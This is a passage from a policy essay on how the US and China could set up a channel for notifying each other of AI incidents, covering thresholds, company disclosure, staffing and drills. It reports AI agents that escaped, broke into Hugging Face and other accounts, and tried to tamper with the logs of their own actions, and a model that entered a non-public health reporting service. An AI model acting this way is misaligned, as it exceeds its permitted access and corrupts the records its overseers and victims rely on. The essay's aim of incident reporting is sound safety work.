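Records of an attack are harder to fake when both sides have their own. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events from the attack, and OpenAI had transcripts of what its agents had written and done. If a notice included times and account names, the victim could compare them with its own logs within hours.

Outside investigators could examine the rest, but it would take longer. METR and Redwood used about 1,300 transcripts and published 91 pages. OpenAI chose both organisations and asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Beijing might not accept those terms for an attack on a Chinese network. The agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions, so Washington could unknowingly pass on false evidence. Investigators would therefore need the victim's records too.

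A deliberate attacker might send a notice and call the attack an accident. The two governments could discourage this by agreeing that every notice must include whatever the victim needs to lock the intruder out. A government that had broken in to spy, or to prepare for later sabotage, would then lose its access by sending a notice, while one whose system had escaped by accident would lose nothing it wanted to keep. This would make the notice a costly signal in the sense used earlier, though an attacker might reveal one way in and keep another. The rule would also fail after an attack that had already done its damage, such as a blackout, because the attacker would have no access left to protect.

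### Which incidents should count?

A low threshold could bury the receiving office in trivial messages. In the July case alone, OpenAI found that its agents had entered four accounts on other services, two of which they had only read. A high threshold could exclude incidents worth reporting. Washington's test for a national security event would probably have excluded the whole July incident, since the victim was a private company. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to set up an "AI red phone" and define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI. But its definition is meant to show when developers should slow down, which is too high a threshold for a simple warning.

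The model's abilities would also make a poor threshold. Under the American executive order of June 2026, officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models get special review. The test is secret because publishing it could reveal what American hackers and defenders can do. Washington would be very unlikely to share the test's figures with Beijing to explain which models the channel covered.

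The threshold for using the channel should take account of whose systems were involved as well as how much harm was done. EconoTimes notes that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a reporting service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's systems instead, Chinese officials would have wanted to know at once, even if it had damaged nothing.

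Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine examples of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. They define an incident broadly enough to include events that could have caused harm but did not, and discuss combining compulsory reports above a threshold with voluntary ones. The two governments could do something similar:

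| What happened | What the responsible government would do |
|---|---|
| An AI system entered the other country's government, military or critical networks | Send a notice at once, whatever the harm |
| An AI system seriously harmed other people or companies there | Send a notice within a day of learning about it |
| An AI system escaped but did not reach the other country | Give a summary at the next regular meeting |
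| Engineers stopped an escape inside the laboratory | Report it voluntarily, without naming the company |

Under this scheme, Washington would have told China about the Hugging Face incident at the next meeting. Reporting the early signs in May would have been voluntary, but they may hold the most useful lesson for other laboratories. They show that staff can see part of a failure without the right managers understanding it. A published threshold would also make silence easier to interpret, because neither government would expect a message about anything below it.

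### Getting the facts out of companies

Both governments would depend on companies for the facts, but OpenAI's published accounts of the July incident do not mention notifying any government. Hugging Face had reported the breach to the police, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions about liability and disclosure. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to delay telling anyone until its lawyers have agreed on the wording.

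Governments could require companies to report serious incidents quickly and promise not to treat a prompt report as an admission of guilt. American companies would want the same protection in China. Chinese companies would have reason to doubt an American promise, because the US government has already told civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and a reported failure could justify wider bans. Neither government could easily bind its courts or legislature in advance, but they could at least agree not to publish incident notices or cite them when announcing sanctions.

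Including industry representatives, as Godek and Elmgren suggest, would add technical knowledge, but it would also bring American companies into discussions with Chinese companies they accuse of copying their models. For urgent notices, it may be better for each company to deal with its own government and for officials to exchange only what the other side needs.

### Who picks up, and how soon?

The duty office can simply relay messages to the right people, so it needs staff at all hours, translators, and a current list of company engineers and senior officials. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already works this way and has handled messages about cyber incidents, so it could be well suited to run the American end. It would need a new link to Beijing, and the Treasury might not want to give up part of a dialogue it leads.

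The channel should set separate deadlines for acknowledging a message and answering it. A duty officer could confirm within an hour that the message had arrived and that the people running the affected network had seen it. Leaders could take a day or more to reply. This would suit slow Chinese decision-making, though Communist Party leaders would have to approve routine acknowledgements in advance. Checking that the network's operators have the message matters because Norway's rocket warning in 1995 reached a Russian ministry but was not passed on. No rule would have made China's defence minister take the American call in 2023, though he might have found a written message easier to accept.

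Military incidents may need their own route. Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels, including the Defense Telephone Link, for incidents involving physical military systems that use AI, such as a drone that fires without orders. The armed forces know where their drones are and can order them home, while a civilian office can do neither. The crisis memorandum that Xinhua listed in September could set out the procedure. It is harder to decide which channel should handle a cyber intrusion, because for several days nobody may know whether a company, a criminal or an army is behind it. The civilian office should therefore accept any notice about an intrusion and pass a copy to the military, so that victims can ask for help before identifying the attacker.

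### Drills, suspension and likely refusals

Daily test messages would show that the line worked and was staffed at the other end. Larger drills could use invented incidents, including one whose cause the sender does not yet know, as in the days before 20 July. In the unofficial exercise of 2020, the Chinese players did not say that a shooting was an accident until the Americans asked. A standard form with a space for the suspected cause would have prompted them to say so. Either government might worry that drills would reveal how it responds to attacks, but the two sides could practise sending and checking messages without acting out retaliation.

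Beijing has often suspended talks in protest, so incident notices should not depend on the talks continuing. Godek and Elmgren would put notification and review inside their dialogue, so China could stop both by suspending it. A short separate agreement could require notices to continue even if one government suspended the meetings. Beijing could then still cancel meetings in protest without stopping the notices. It might refuse such an agreement, since many Chinese officials think safety arrangements encourage American risk-taking, and some would want something in return for promising never to suspend the channel. Washington has kept chip controls out of the talks and would probably not loosen them in exchange for that promise.

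Both governments would refuse to report their own spying. If Chinese officials asked about an intrusion by American intelligence, the American duty officer might not know about it or might have orders to deny it. A denial would therefore be worth little, much less than an admission that came with working instructions for shutting out the intruder.
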